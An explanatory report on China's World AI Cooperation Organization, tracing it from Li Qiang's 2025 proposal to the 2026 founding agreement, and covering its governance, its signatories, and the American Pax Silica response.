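# China's World AI Cooperation Organization, from Li Qiang's 2025 proposal to its founding

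## What did Li Qiang propose in July 2025, and how did he justify it?

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body through which China wants countries to develop, share and govern artificial intelligence together. Li Qiang, China's premier and second-ranking official, proposed it on 26 July 2025 in a speech opening the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement founding it, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

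States create an intergovernmental organization, such as the World Health Organization, by agreement. Governments are its members, and they define its powers in a founding text. In July 2025 China had not published a founding text for WAICO. The public had Li's speech, a vice foreign minister's remarks that afternoon, and an action plan that does not mention the organization.

WAIC is part trade fair and part diplomatic meeting. National ministries founded it in 2018, according to *China-Proposed Global AI Organization Launched at WAIC* by Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site. Huanqiu's *共绘全球人工智能发展蓝图* (2025) lists the Foreign Ministry, the science and industry ministries, the internet regulator and the Shanghai city government among the 2025 hosts. Cyprus Mail's *China's Premier Li proposes global AI cooperation organisation* (2025) reports that more than 800 companies took part, most of them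 Chinese. Diplomats attend under the event's second title, the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance.

### The bodies already in the field

Governments already had several places to talk about AI. The United Nations was setting up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose experts assess the evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for member states. The Dialogue opened in New York two months after Li's speech, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025). A group of mostly advanced economies had founded the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) in 2020 around human rights and democratic values, and the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, now hosts it. The AI safety summits began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. Mark Scott recalls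 in the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action plans* that China and the United States both signed the voluntary declaration there.

Much of Li's later argument already appears in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), a statement of principles issued in October 2023. It says that all countries, whatever their size or social system, should have equal rights to develop and use AI. It opposes "exclusive groups", technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", a phrase Chinese diplomats commonly use for American sanctions and export controls. Its last paragraph supports discussions, within the UN framework, on an international institution to govern AI.

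Less than two years later, Li proposed a somewhat different institution. China itself would convene the new body, which would operate alongside the UN, and its name referred to cooperation, whereas the 2023 text had referred to governing. Chinese officials presented this as continuity. It looks more like a change of approach, though one could argue that the 2023 text committed China only to "discussions".

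### What Li said

Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported the speech in *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (2025). The article has one sentence on the organization, which the Chinese government proposes creating. Nearly everything else is an argument for international cooperation on AI, and the article doesn't explain how far each part of that argument supports a new body.

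Li began by saying that language models and "embodied" AI (roughly, robots) were improving fast and that AI had become a new engine of economic growth. He said it had also brought risks, and named machine hallucination, deepfakes and AI proliferation, as China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported. He argued that countries therefore urgently needed more agreement on how to balance development against security. (The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety, so the phrase covers accidents as well as attacks.) Li added that however the technology changed, it had to remain a tool under human control.

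Li then made two complaints, one about fragmentation and the other about concentration. In the passage that Cyprus Mail quoted, he said that countries differ greatly in their regulatory ideas and institutional rules, and that they should form a framework with broad consensus as soon as possible. He also complained that a few countries and companies hold the key resources. *China’s Premier takes aim at AI ‘Monopoly’ as US effort quickens* (2025), a Bloomberg story republished by Parwaz Radio, reports his warning that AI will become an "exclusive game" for them if monopoly and restriction continue. Li named no country, but he listed a shortage of AI chips and limits on the exchange of talent among the obstacles. Washington was restricting sales of the most advanced chips to China at the time, so few listeners can have missed the reference.

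Li's two complaints, fragmented rules and concentrated technology, call for different remedies. Fixing fragmented rules requires a forum that includes the governments whose rules differ most, in practice the United States, the European Union and China. Without them, a new body would add to the fragmentation. To make the technology less concentrated, China and a large group of poorer countries could start sharing models, training and software without anyone else's permission. Li therefore made a stronger case for a body that shares technology than for one that makes rules.

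He closed his argument with three suggestions. *Global Solidarity in the AI Era* (2025), from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, lists them as universal access, innovation cooperation and stronger joint governance. For access, China would share its experience and products, especially with the Global South (the developing countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Pacific). For innovation, it would do joint research with other countries and be more open with open-source technology. In Xinhua's account, he called for a common framework for governance but made no comparable offer.

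### What Ma Zhaoxu and unnamed officials added

Most of what people knew about WAICO in the summer of 2025 came from sources other than Li. Xinhua's *Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization* (2025) cited unnamed "sources involved in the matter" for the plan to put the headquarters in Shanghai, the organization's first aims, and China's readiness to discuss arrangements with countries willing to join. A day later, Cao's *Nation helps to boost AI development, governance* (2025) attributed much of the same wording to Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu. That wording also appears in the ministry's own text, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (Ma, 2025). These reports amount to one official line, so their agreement shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

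Ma set three goals for the organization:

- deepening cooperation on innovation, with WAICO as a platform "connecting supply with demand" and lowering barriers to the movement of what AI production needs;
- closing the AI divide, the gap between countries that can build and use advanced AI and those that cannot, by carrying out a capacity-building resolution which China had sponsored and the UN General Assembly had adopted by consensus in 2024;
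- coordinating countries' development strategies, rules and technical standards, and so gradually forming a global framework.

Two days earlier, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun had announced the agenda for the whole conference, according to the briefing report by Huang (2025), *外交部:推动人工智能朝着有益、安全、公平方向健康有序发展*. Its three topics match the headings of Ma's three goals almost word for word. This weakly suggests that officials had borrowed the conference's themes for the organization and had not yet drafted a mandate for it.

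### Multilateralism and the Global South

Ma gave two reasons for the proposal, and both affect what kind of body WAICO could be. One was multilateralism, which he described as "extensive consultation and joint contribution for shared benefit", a set phrase that also appears, slightly varied, in the 2023 Initiative. It means that states discuss matters as equals, each contributes what it can, and all gain.

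Taking this seriously rules out many designs for the organization. Any state must be able to join, whatever its political system, whereas GPAI was founded on a commitment to democratic values. The rules must also leave room for national differences, and Ma promised to respect sovereignty and "diversified policies and practices". Such an organization should attract members easily but have difficulty getting them to accept binding commitments.

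Other parts of Ma's remarks fit awkwardly with equal consultation. Ma wanted the organization based in Shanghai to make use of China's "first mover advantage", and spoke of sharing the opportunities of Chinese modernization with the world. China would convene and host the organization, and would presumably be the largest supplier. Consultation could still be equal, but Ma named no voting rule or other safeguard to protect that equality.

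Li's other reason was the needs of the Global South, and the gap in computing power is real. At a forum during the conference, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said Africa had just under 1 percent of the world's data center capacity and fewer than 1,000 of the chips (GPUs) that train AI models (China Daily, 2025). A single large training cluster holds many times that many GPUs. Developing countries had also called for a remedy. Iria Puyosa, writing for the Atlantic Council, points out that China and the G77 group of developing nations have long argued together that global governance should respond to countries at different stages of development.

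This reason suggests a service organization that would train officials and engineers, set up joint projects and match buyers with sellers. Such a body can function without American membership, but it needs resources, and Li and Ma did not specify a budget or an amount of computing power.

It also needs to answer the suspicion that capacity building is really export promotion. Kenton Thibaut, in the same Atlantic Council collection, describes selling Chinese technology as part of China's diplomatic strategy and says Huawei offers governments ready-made AI packages, often with financing and with training that promotes Chinese approaches to governance. Ma's "supply with demand" fits that description. But the two motives can coexist. A ministry that gets a cheap, working system benefits, even if it then depends on the seller for repairs and updates.

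### The Action Plan

On the day of the speech, the conference also issued the thirteen-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). Its status is a little unclear, because China Daily wrote that the conference "adopted" it, while Huanqiu said the Foreign Ministry released it, and the published text lists no endorsing states. The plan is worded as an appeal ("we call for", "we need to") and sets no deadlines.

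The proposals on capacity building are the most concrete. Under point 12, leading AI countries should help developing ones through shared infrastructure, joint laboratories, training programs, datasets, industry matchmaking, and platforms where countries recognize each other's safety assessments. Sovereignty is one of the guiding principles, and point 11 makes respect for it one basis of a UN-centered system of digital governance. In practice, this means each government decides how to regulate AI at home. Konstantinos Komaitis, writing for the Atlantic Council, interprets the term as cover for state control. It can also mean that a small country can buy foreign technology without adopting the seller's rules.

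Point 10 of the Action Plan is devoted to safety. Its measures include timely risk assessment, management in tiers according to risk, a testing system, ways to trace AI services to prevent misuse, information sharing about threats, and emergency response. The list is sensible, and many Western regulators could have written it. But the Action Plan names no institution to carry out these measures, sets no threshold at which a model counts as dangerous, and places no duty on developers to stop.

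The plan never mentions WAICO, although it would have been an obvious candidate for inclusion. Point 2 expresses only a general wish for international platforms for scientific and technological cooperation, while point 11 supports the UN panel and the UN dialogue by name. Perhaps the drafters finished before the government decided to announce the organization, or perhaps they wanted a text that countries could welcome without taking a view on a new body, but there is no direct evidence for either explanation. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025), the organizers also launched the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at the same opening ceremony. The center can be confused with WAICO, but it is a separate institution.

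### The American plan of three days earlier

On 23 July the Trump administration had published its own AI Action Plan. The introduction, reproduced with researchers' comments in *Noteworthy* (2025) by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI that the United States and its allies must win. The plan's international part has a section headed "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies".

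AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has a copy of that section in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The section covers existing bodies: the UN, the OECD, the G7 and G20, the International Telecommunication Union and ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses. The administration complained that too many of their efforts promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or had come under the influence of Chinese companies seeking to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It told the State and Commerce Departments to use the American position in such bodies to promote innovation and American values and to "counter authoritarian influence". Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) calls opposition to Chinese influence a recurring theme of the whole plan.

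The administration meant to contest China inside existing organizations, and three days after its plan came out, China proposed a new organization. The timing is weak evidence that Li was answering the American plan, because WAIC is an annual event and China had already invited delegations from more than 40 countries and organizations by the day after the plan came out. Graham Brookie of the Atlantic Council thinks the timing was no coincidence, and he may be right about the publicity.

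The two governments also made similar offers. Washington wanted to export American hardware, models and standards to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", and Li offered Chinese experience and products to the Global South. But the American offer came with an alliance and pressure to adopt US export controls, whereas Ma welcomed all countries that were "sincere and willing". At least on paper, China set fewer conditions for governments that wanted technology from both sides.

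### What the proposal left open

As of August 2025, Chinese officials had not said who would fund WAICO, how members would vote, who would run the secretariat, or whether the organization could adopt binding rules. This left invited governments with little information for deciding whether to join. The location of its headquarters was also undecided, and China said only that it was "currently considering" the question.

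WAICO's relationship with the UN was also vague. Ma called the UN the "main channel" of AI governance and said WAICO would complement its work, but also wanted WAICO to help form a global framework with standards and norms. The Action Plan backed the established standards organizations, including the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Nobody explained which body would write a given standard, or what would happen if WAICO's members preferred a different standard.

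WAICO's role in safety was just as unsettled. Li had spoken of human control and the risks of proliferation, but Ma's three goals for the organization did not include testing models, reporting incidents or limiting dangerous systems. No official statement supported the hope that WAICO would take up the tasks in point 10, while there was more support for the expectation that it would be a trade and training body. China invited willing countries to join the preparatory work and gave no date for finishing it.

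## How did the proposal become an organization, and what does its founding agreement provide?

China went from Li's speech to a signed treaty in ten days less than a year. In that time, President Xi Jinping replaced Li as the proposal's main advocate, but the official reasons for it barely changed.

### From Gyeongju to the June press conference

Xi first presented the plan at a multilateral summit on 1 November 2025, during the second session of the APEC leaders' meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). APEC is a forum of 21 economies around the Pacific.

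Li had warned of monopoly and offered Chinese products and experience. In Gyeongju, Xi presented the organization as a way to make AI a public good for the whole world, through cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Those subjects had been only the last of Ma Zhaoxu's three goals in July, and Li had argued less convincingly for that part of the plan than for the rest. Xi may have chosen them because APEC includes the United States, Japan, Canada and Australia, which have little use for Chinese training courses but would have to agree to any global rules.

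On 17 June 2026 the State Council Information Office, the Chinese cabinet's press office, held a press conference on a white paper titled *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*. Officials there said China was speeding up the creation of WAICO, according to CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's international channel. Fudan's report adds that China welcomed all parties to join. CGTN cited multilateralism and the needs of the Global South as justifications for the project, as Ma and Li had eleven months earlier.

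On 25 June, Serbia's cabinet approved a basis for negotiating and concluding the agreement, according to Tanjug's *Serbia becomes WAICO founding member* (2026). The cabinet expected the move to help with scientific cooperation, shared know-how and joint research projects, all part of the technology-sharing half of Li's case.

Serbia gave its officials this authority exactly three weeks before the signing, which left little time to change a text that 28 other governments also had to accept. Belgrade may have already worked on the draft informally, or it may have been content to sign roughly the text China presented. We can't tell from one country's paperwork how the others prepared, but the timing raises doubt about how much of the "extensive consultation" that Ma had promised went into the wording.

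### The signing, and Xi's pledges a day later

Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement for China in Shanghai on 16 July. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists other signers, including a Kazakh deputy prime minister who is also minister for AI, the foreign ministers of Laos and Pakistan, Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs, and a deputy chief of staff from the Russian president's office. South Africa sent its science minister, Blade Nzimande. The mix of posts suggests that some governments see WAICO mainly as diplomacy and others as industrial or research policy, which could matter once they have to agree on what it should do.

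Xi opened WAIC the next morning. BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference & High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2026) reproduces the whole speech. He said that WAICO had "come into being" and that the vision of a year earlier was now a reality. He also listed it among China's "international public goods", starting with his own Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. He uses the term more loosely than economists do, for things that a country supplies to the world. The speech doesn't mention Li. Some outside accounts have adopted this version of the history. *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), from CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, credits Xi with proposing the organization.

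Much of the speech was familiar. Xi called for a governance framework based on consensus "at an early date", much as Li had, and for closer alignment of national strategies, rules and technical standards. On security, he wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI always under human control. He did not assign any of this work to WAICO. He also objected to governments that stretch the idea of national security too far in AI, most likely a reference to American chip controls.

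He ended with three pledges for the next five years:

- 5,000 places for developing countries in AI training and seminar programs;
- centers for cooperation on AI applications, to be developed with six groupings: BRICS (a club of large emerging economies), the Shanghai Cooperation Organization (a security and economic bloc that includes China and Russia), the African Union, the Arab League, and the regional blocs of Southeast Asia and of Latin America and the Caribbean;
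- access for 30 countries to MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system that uses AI.

The training pledge amounts to only 1,000 places a year, or seven or eight per country if China spread them evenly over roughly 130 developing countries. That would be enough for a small ministry to staff an AI office over time, but not to build an industry, and Xi didn't say whether a "seminar" lasts a week or a year. MAZU is easier to judge, because in five years anyone can count the countries that use it. The centers are the vaguest of the three pledges, with no sites, budgets or opening dates. Xi pledged no computing power, although the UN's technology envoy had stressed Africa's shortage of it a year earlier.

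All three pledges came from the Chinese government. Xi said that "China" would provide the places and develop the centers, and he did not make any of it depend on WAICO membership. The African Union, for instance, includes nearly every state on the continent, but only 13 African states had signed the agreement by early August. A government that stays out of WAICO can probably still send its officials on the courses, which weakens one reason to join. China can also start capacity building before WAICO has any staff, and could hand the programs over to it later.

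### Status and aims

China's Foreign Ministry has summarized the agreement's provisions on status, aims and seat. For most of the rest, the fullest account is *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, which follows Chinese standard-setting for European standards organizations. It cites a copy of the agreement at the Digital Watch Observatory, an online resource on digital policy. The details below about the Council, the Secretariat and observers are therefore second-hand, and a summary can easily lose the difference between "shall", which obliges members to act, and "may", which does not.

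The agreement makes WAICO an "independent intergovernmental international organization", in the ministry's translation. Such an organization normally has its own legal personality, so it can hire staff, own property and sign contracts in its own name. "Independent" describes its position among other organizations, not how much influence the host will have inside it. Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business news service, describes it as outside the UN system, although the agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter.

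The agreement also places the organization's seat in Shanghai, a choice that was still open in 2025. Organizations of this kind usually sign a separate headquarters agreement with the host country, covering visas, taxes and the immunity of staff from local courts. For WAICO, that document could matter as much as the founding text, because Secretariat officials will live in China and may need its protections if they come into conflict with the Chinese government.

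The ministry lists two aims: to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, and to keep AI development healthy and orderly in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". A year earlier, that phrase had been the headline of a report on the Foreign Ministry's briefing before WAIC 2025. It is broad enough for almost any government to accept, which is useful in a founding text, but it gives staff little help in choosing between projects. SESEC lists further, somewhat more specific aims, including closing the AI divide, reducing risks and creating a "non-discriminatory environment" for AI development. A member could cite that last phrase against export controls, but it would bind only member governments, and the United States has not joined.

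### What WAICO will do

SESEC lists three work priorities for WAICO. The first is to build capacity through policy exchanges, technological cooperation, training and joint research. The second is to match supply with demand, encourage joint open-source projects and advance "AI+", the Chinese term for using AI across ordinary industries. The third is to support the UN by helping to carry out the Sustainable Development Goals and the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement among UN members on digital policy.

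The first two goals are Ma's from 2025, with small changes. In SESEC's list, support for the UN replaces Ma's third goal, common rules and standards. This could suggest that China dropped its most contentious ambition to win signatures.

RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) makes that doubtful. The RCC is a body of post-Soviet communications authorities, and six of its member states signed the agreement on 16 July. Its account lists WAICO's main functions as harmonizing technical standards, ensuring that systems can work together, and supporting open-source software. So standards appear to have remained a function, even if SESEC doesn't count them as a priority. Both accounts can be right, because a treaty often gives an organization more functions than it plans to use at first.

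A technical standard is an agreed specification, such as a data format or a test that a medical AI system must pass. Harmonizing standards means aligning national versions so that a product approved in one country does not need to be tested again in another. In a statement issued on 17 July, the chair of WAIC also backed mutual recognition, a looser method in which each country keeps its own standard but accepts products approved under another's. Small buyers gain from either method because they can mix suppliers and replace any that disappoint them. The largest seller also gains if its own standard becomes the common one.

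Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) says that China wants to set the rules for the use of AI. If so, the agreement, as SESEC and the RCC summarize it, is a rather weak tool. Neither summary lists a duty on members to adopt a WAICO standard, change their laws, share models or report accidents. The activities they list are exchanges, training, matching and support. But standards often spread without a legal duty. A ministry that buys a complete system from one supplier also gets that supplier's formats and test methods, so WAICO could spread Chinese standards without passing any rules if it were good at matching buyers with Chinese sellers.

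### Who decides

The agreement sets up a Council, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. Many international organizations have three bodies instead: an assembly of all members that meets occasionally, a smaller board that directs the work between sessions, and a permanent staff that does the work. SESEC describes only two for WAICO and doesn't say whether every member sits on the Council. Including every member would be practical with a few dozen members. If only some sit on it, the clause on how they are chosen becomes one of the most important in the agreement.

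The Council can also create subsidiary bodies and working groups as it sees fit. It could therefore decide to move WAICO into new fields, including testing dangerous models, without a new treaty, as long as the work fits the organization's aims.

Any state may join, according to SESEC, and the WAIC chair's statement says that WAICO "shall be open to all countries". Ma's multilateralism called for this open membership. The Council may also admit any non-member state or intergovernmental organization as an observer, which normally attends meetings and receives documents but has no vote. Observer status may appeal more than membership to a European government that wants to know what WAICO is drafting. SESEC's description of observers covers only states and intergovernmental organizations, so the companies that build the leading models would have to take part in some other way, perhaps through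 working groups.

Neither the ministry's summary nor SESEC's includes the rules on voting, finances or withdrawal, which would reveal much about how equal the members are. If the Council decides by consensus, every member has a veto, so China can't push a standard through, but any one government can also stall the organization. Majority voting would be faster and would favor whoever can win over the most small states. If votes were weighted by financial contribution, as at the International Monetary Fund, China would probably dominate.

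Funding raises the same issue less obviously. An organization can charge each member a fixed share, usually based on the size of its economy, or it can rely on donations. The signatories include Lesotho, Togo and Dominica, whose shares would be tiny, so China would presumably pay for most of the work under either system. Fixed shares would at least give the Secretariat a predictable income, while donors usually say how they want their money used.

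Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party can't withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. Most founding agreements include an exit clause that lets a member leave after giving notice.

### Signing and being bound

The Chinese ministry wrote that the 29 countries became founding members by signing, but a signature does not always have that effect. Under Article 11 of the Vienna Convention, quoted in a legal analysis of West African court protocols by Afronomicslaw (2026), a state may consent to be bound by signing, ratifying or acceding, among other ways, or by any other method the parties agree on. The treaty normally specifies which is required.

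Some treaties bind a state as soon as its minister signs. Under others, the signature only confirms the text and shows that the state intends to join. The state becomes a party only when its government deposits a formal document of ratification, usually after parliament approves the treaty. In the meantime, the Vienna Convention obliges the state not to undermine the treaty's purpose.

Serbia recently took the longer route, which includes ratification, with the International Organization for Mediation. The convention founding that organization opened for signature in Hong Kong on 30 May 2025. Serbia's National Assembly then had to consider a separate law, *Закон о потврђивању Конвенцијe о оснивању Међународне организације за медијацију*, whose first article confirms the convention and whose second sets out its full text. If WAICO's agreement also requires ratification, Serbia will presumably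 need a similar law for it.

Entry into force is a separate step. A treaty usually takes effect once a set number of states have ratified it, sometimes after a further waiting period, and then only for those states. The number can be very low, so an organization can start work with a handful of members while dozens of other signatories still await parliamentary approval. If a treaty sets no condition, the Vienna Convention requires all the negotiating states to consent to be bound before it takes effect, which could take years for WAICO.

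Neither the ministry's summary nor SESEC's gives WAICO's condition for entry into force or the form of consent it requires, and official statements conflict on whether the organization already exists. Xi spoke on 17 July as though it did, but the chair's statement of the same day said WAICO "will be" the first intergovernmental organization on AI and "will be guided by" a set of principles. The future tense fits a treaty that is not yet in effect, though it may only reflect a translator's habits. The phrase "founding member" doesn't show whether the treaty is in effect either, because Tanjug already applied it to Serbia in June, before any government had signed.

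Five more states, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam, signed on 31 July in the presence of Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC counts them among eight states that joined after the ceremony, along with Tanzania, Dominica and Georgia, and describes all eight as "acceding". In treaty law, accession means joining without having signed, and it binds a state in a single step. But Fudan reports that the five signed, so the agreement stayed open for signature after the ceremony, and these states may be in the same legal position as the first 29.

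The founding agreement had 37 signatories by 7 August, when SESEC published its account. Founding treaties usually require ratification because they commit states to payments and to immunities for foreign staff, so it is safer to treat the 37 governments as signatories than as members already bound. SESEC reported that WAICO was still finalizing its leadership and governance at that date.

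## How have foreign governments responded?

Russia, South Korea, Germany, Qatar and South Africa sent representatives to the roundtable at WAIC in July 2025, according to TeckNexus' *China Proposes Global AI Governance Body at WAIC*, which doesn't report what any of them said. Russia and South Africa signed the founding agreement a year later. But South Korea, Qatar and Germany joined Pax Silica, an American-led grouping on AI supply chains that Washington now treats as incompatible with WAICO.

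No country formally announced that it was joining before the signing ceremony, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Serbia came close with its cabinet's decision in June. We can't infer much from the other countries' silence, because they had no text to accept or refuse for at least the first part of that year.

### Who signed

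SESEC lists the first 37 signatories by region, counting Russia under Asia and Georgia under Europe.

| Region | Signed 16 July 2026 | Signed 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (16) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa (13) | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
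| Latin America and Caribbean (5) | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe (3) | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

All eight later states signed the agreement, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Brunei and Togo sent ministers, and their embassies in Beijing represented the other six.

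About a month after the founding, the organization had 38 signatories, according to The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post and doesn't name the newcomer. In November, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun still spoke of 38 founding members and invited more countries to join, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), a blog post summarizing the ministry's briefing. Either no country signed between August and November, or the ministry counts only early signers as founding members.

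SESEC repeats a Chinese research center's estimate that the first 37 countries hold nearly half of the world's territory and population. This overstates their share of the population, which is closer to two-fifths, and China accounts for more than 40 percent of the group's population. The group is politically mixed and includes Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa as well as Iran, Belarus and Myanmar. By the end of July, all of the ten BRICS countries except India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates had signed.

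### What members hope to get

The organizers of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance collected more than 1,500 written submissions before its first session in Geneva in July 2026. Governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the Brookings Institution in Washington. Capacity building is also WAICO's first work priority.

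Oman gave the fullest explanation of its decision to sign. Ali Al Shidhani, the communications undersecretary who signed for it, said membership would strengthen the country's AI capabilities, help it share knowledge with other members, and give it access to the latest technologies and research (Ameerudheen, 2026, *Oman signs agreement establishing global AI cooperation body*, Muscat Daily). The published summaries of the agreement mention no duty on members to share anything, so that access isn't assured. Al Shidhani also wanted Oman to help write international rules. He presented the signing as a follow-up to Oman's participation in the UN dialogue the week before, and said that Oman puts its views to forums in both the East and the West, which suggests he didn't think he was choosing a side.

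Ethiopia's innovation ministry described the decision to join WAICO as a sign of the country's "growing commitment" to AI, digital transformation and international cooperation, in a statement quoted in Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). The ministry then praised WAICO's aims in nearly the same words as the agreement. Xinhua's report mentions no project, sum of money or number of training places that Ethiopia expects to receive.

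Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, went to Shanghai himself. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he thanked China for its leadership and said WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI. Some of this is courtesy, since Tokayev was a guest at China's conference and China's news agency chose which of his words to report. But he spoke about influence over an institution, whereas Oman spoke mostly about technology.

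Indonesia is one of the largest democracies to sign, but its reasons are less clear. In its record of the ceremony, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives no member's reasons for joining. An unnamed Asian diplomat offered a regional explanation in remarks to Reuters quoted by The Next Web, saying that China had been "making inroads" in Southeast Asia through capacity building and presented itself as speaking up for countries left behind.

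Indonesia's other agreements also help to explain its decision. In February 2026 it signed a trade agreement with the United States that includes notable provisions on critical minerals, the metals and other raw materials needed for chips and batteries. Malaysia and Cambodia had signed similar deals four months earlier. Simanjuntak (2026), writing for the Asia Society Policy Institute, argues that such bilateral deals give Southeast Asian governments much of the investment and market access they could expect from Pax Silica, without visible alignment with Washington. Her argument is about Pax Silica, not WAICO, but all three countries later joined WAICO by signing the Chinese agreement. Signing in Shanghai could also be seen as visible alignment, though the agreement appears, from the available summaries, to require less of them than Pax Silica would.

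### Guterres in Shanghai

UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and spoke at the opening of WAIC the next day. Xinhua quotes him calling WAICO a "natural development" of the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi proposed in 2023. He added that governing AI could not be left to a handful of countries or companies, and that "every nation needs a seat at the table."

The UN secretary-general's attendance at the ceremony and warm description of WAICO were useful to China, which had promised from the start that the organization would complement the UN. He probably wouldn't have attended if he considered it a threat to the UN's work. But his attendance doesn't make WAICO a UN body or commit any of the UN's 193 member states. Under the UN Charter, an outside organization becomes a specialized agency through an agreement with the UN's Economic and Social Council that the General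 Assembly must approve. Representatives of other countries and international organizations also attended without signing anything.

Guterres's remark about every nation also fits the UN's Global Dialogue better than WAICO. He had opened the Dialogue in Geneva eleven days earlier, and the UN had convened all its members for it, whereas only 29 states signed in Shanghai. He may have meant to encourage WAICO to admit more countries, or to remind his hosts that a universal forum already existed.

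### The American response

The United States rejected the idea behind WAICO before the organization existed. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology director, told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that governments should firmly reject attempts at global governance of AI. He said AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralized control". His objection applied as much to the UN as to a Shanghai-based organization like WAICO.

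Kratsios agreed with Li Qiang that developing countries were falling behind in adopting AI. He proposed American exports as the remedy, with several kinds of help attached:

- a Tech Prosperity Corps, which would send technical volunteers through the Peace Corps;
- a new fund at the World Bank to help countries overcome barriers to adopting AI;
- a scheme to include partner countries' own AI companies in American export packages.

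The United States was also offering capacity building, but through its own agencies and the World Bank. A ministry that wants trained staff and working software could reasonably accept both the American and Chinese offers, if both governments allow it.

The State Department had already launched Pax Silica, Latin for "silicon peace", in December 2025. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF, lists the founders as the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 the Pax Silica Declaration had 25 signatories. They cooperate on AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers, and want to depend less on sources they consider vulnerable, mainly China.

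The declaration is non-binding. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *Pax Silica*, members get access to shared investment opportunities, and the framework encourages them to pursue joint projects and coordinate their export controls. Initial funding is modest. Tanner and colleagues report that in July the State Department invited bids to build a system that speeds up shipments of chips and minerals. It expected to sign three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million. The system will begin with a pilot in Panama's ports.

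Ten partners, including the European Union, Germany and Kazakhstan, joined Pax Silica at its second summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a separate, looser text there, usually called the AI Opportunity Statement. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published a copy as the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. The signatories support regulation that favors innovation, plan joint research on energy, minerals and chips, and will "explore opportunities" to export AI technology together. They don't promise to stay out of other organizations, and the text doesn't mention China.

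### The draft letter

*US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, a Reuters report of 14 August (Martina, 2026), described a draft State Department letter to the signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. The drafters wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and called signing the Pax Silica Declaration a commitment that a country could not combine with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft did not name China or WAICO, but an unnamed American official told Reuters that "you can't have it both ways" and described the rival initiative as one designed by China.

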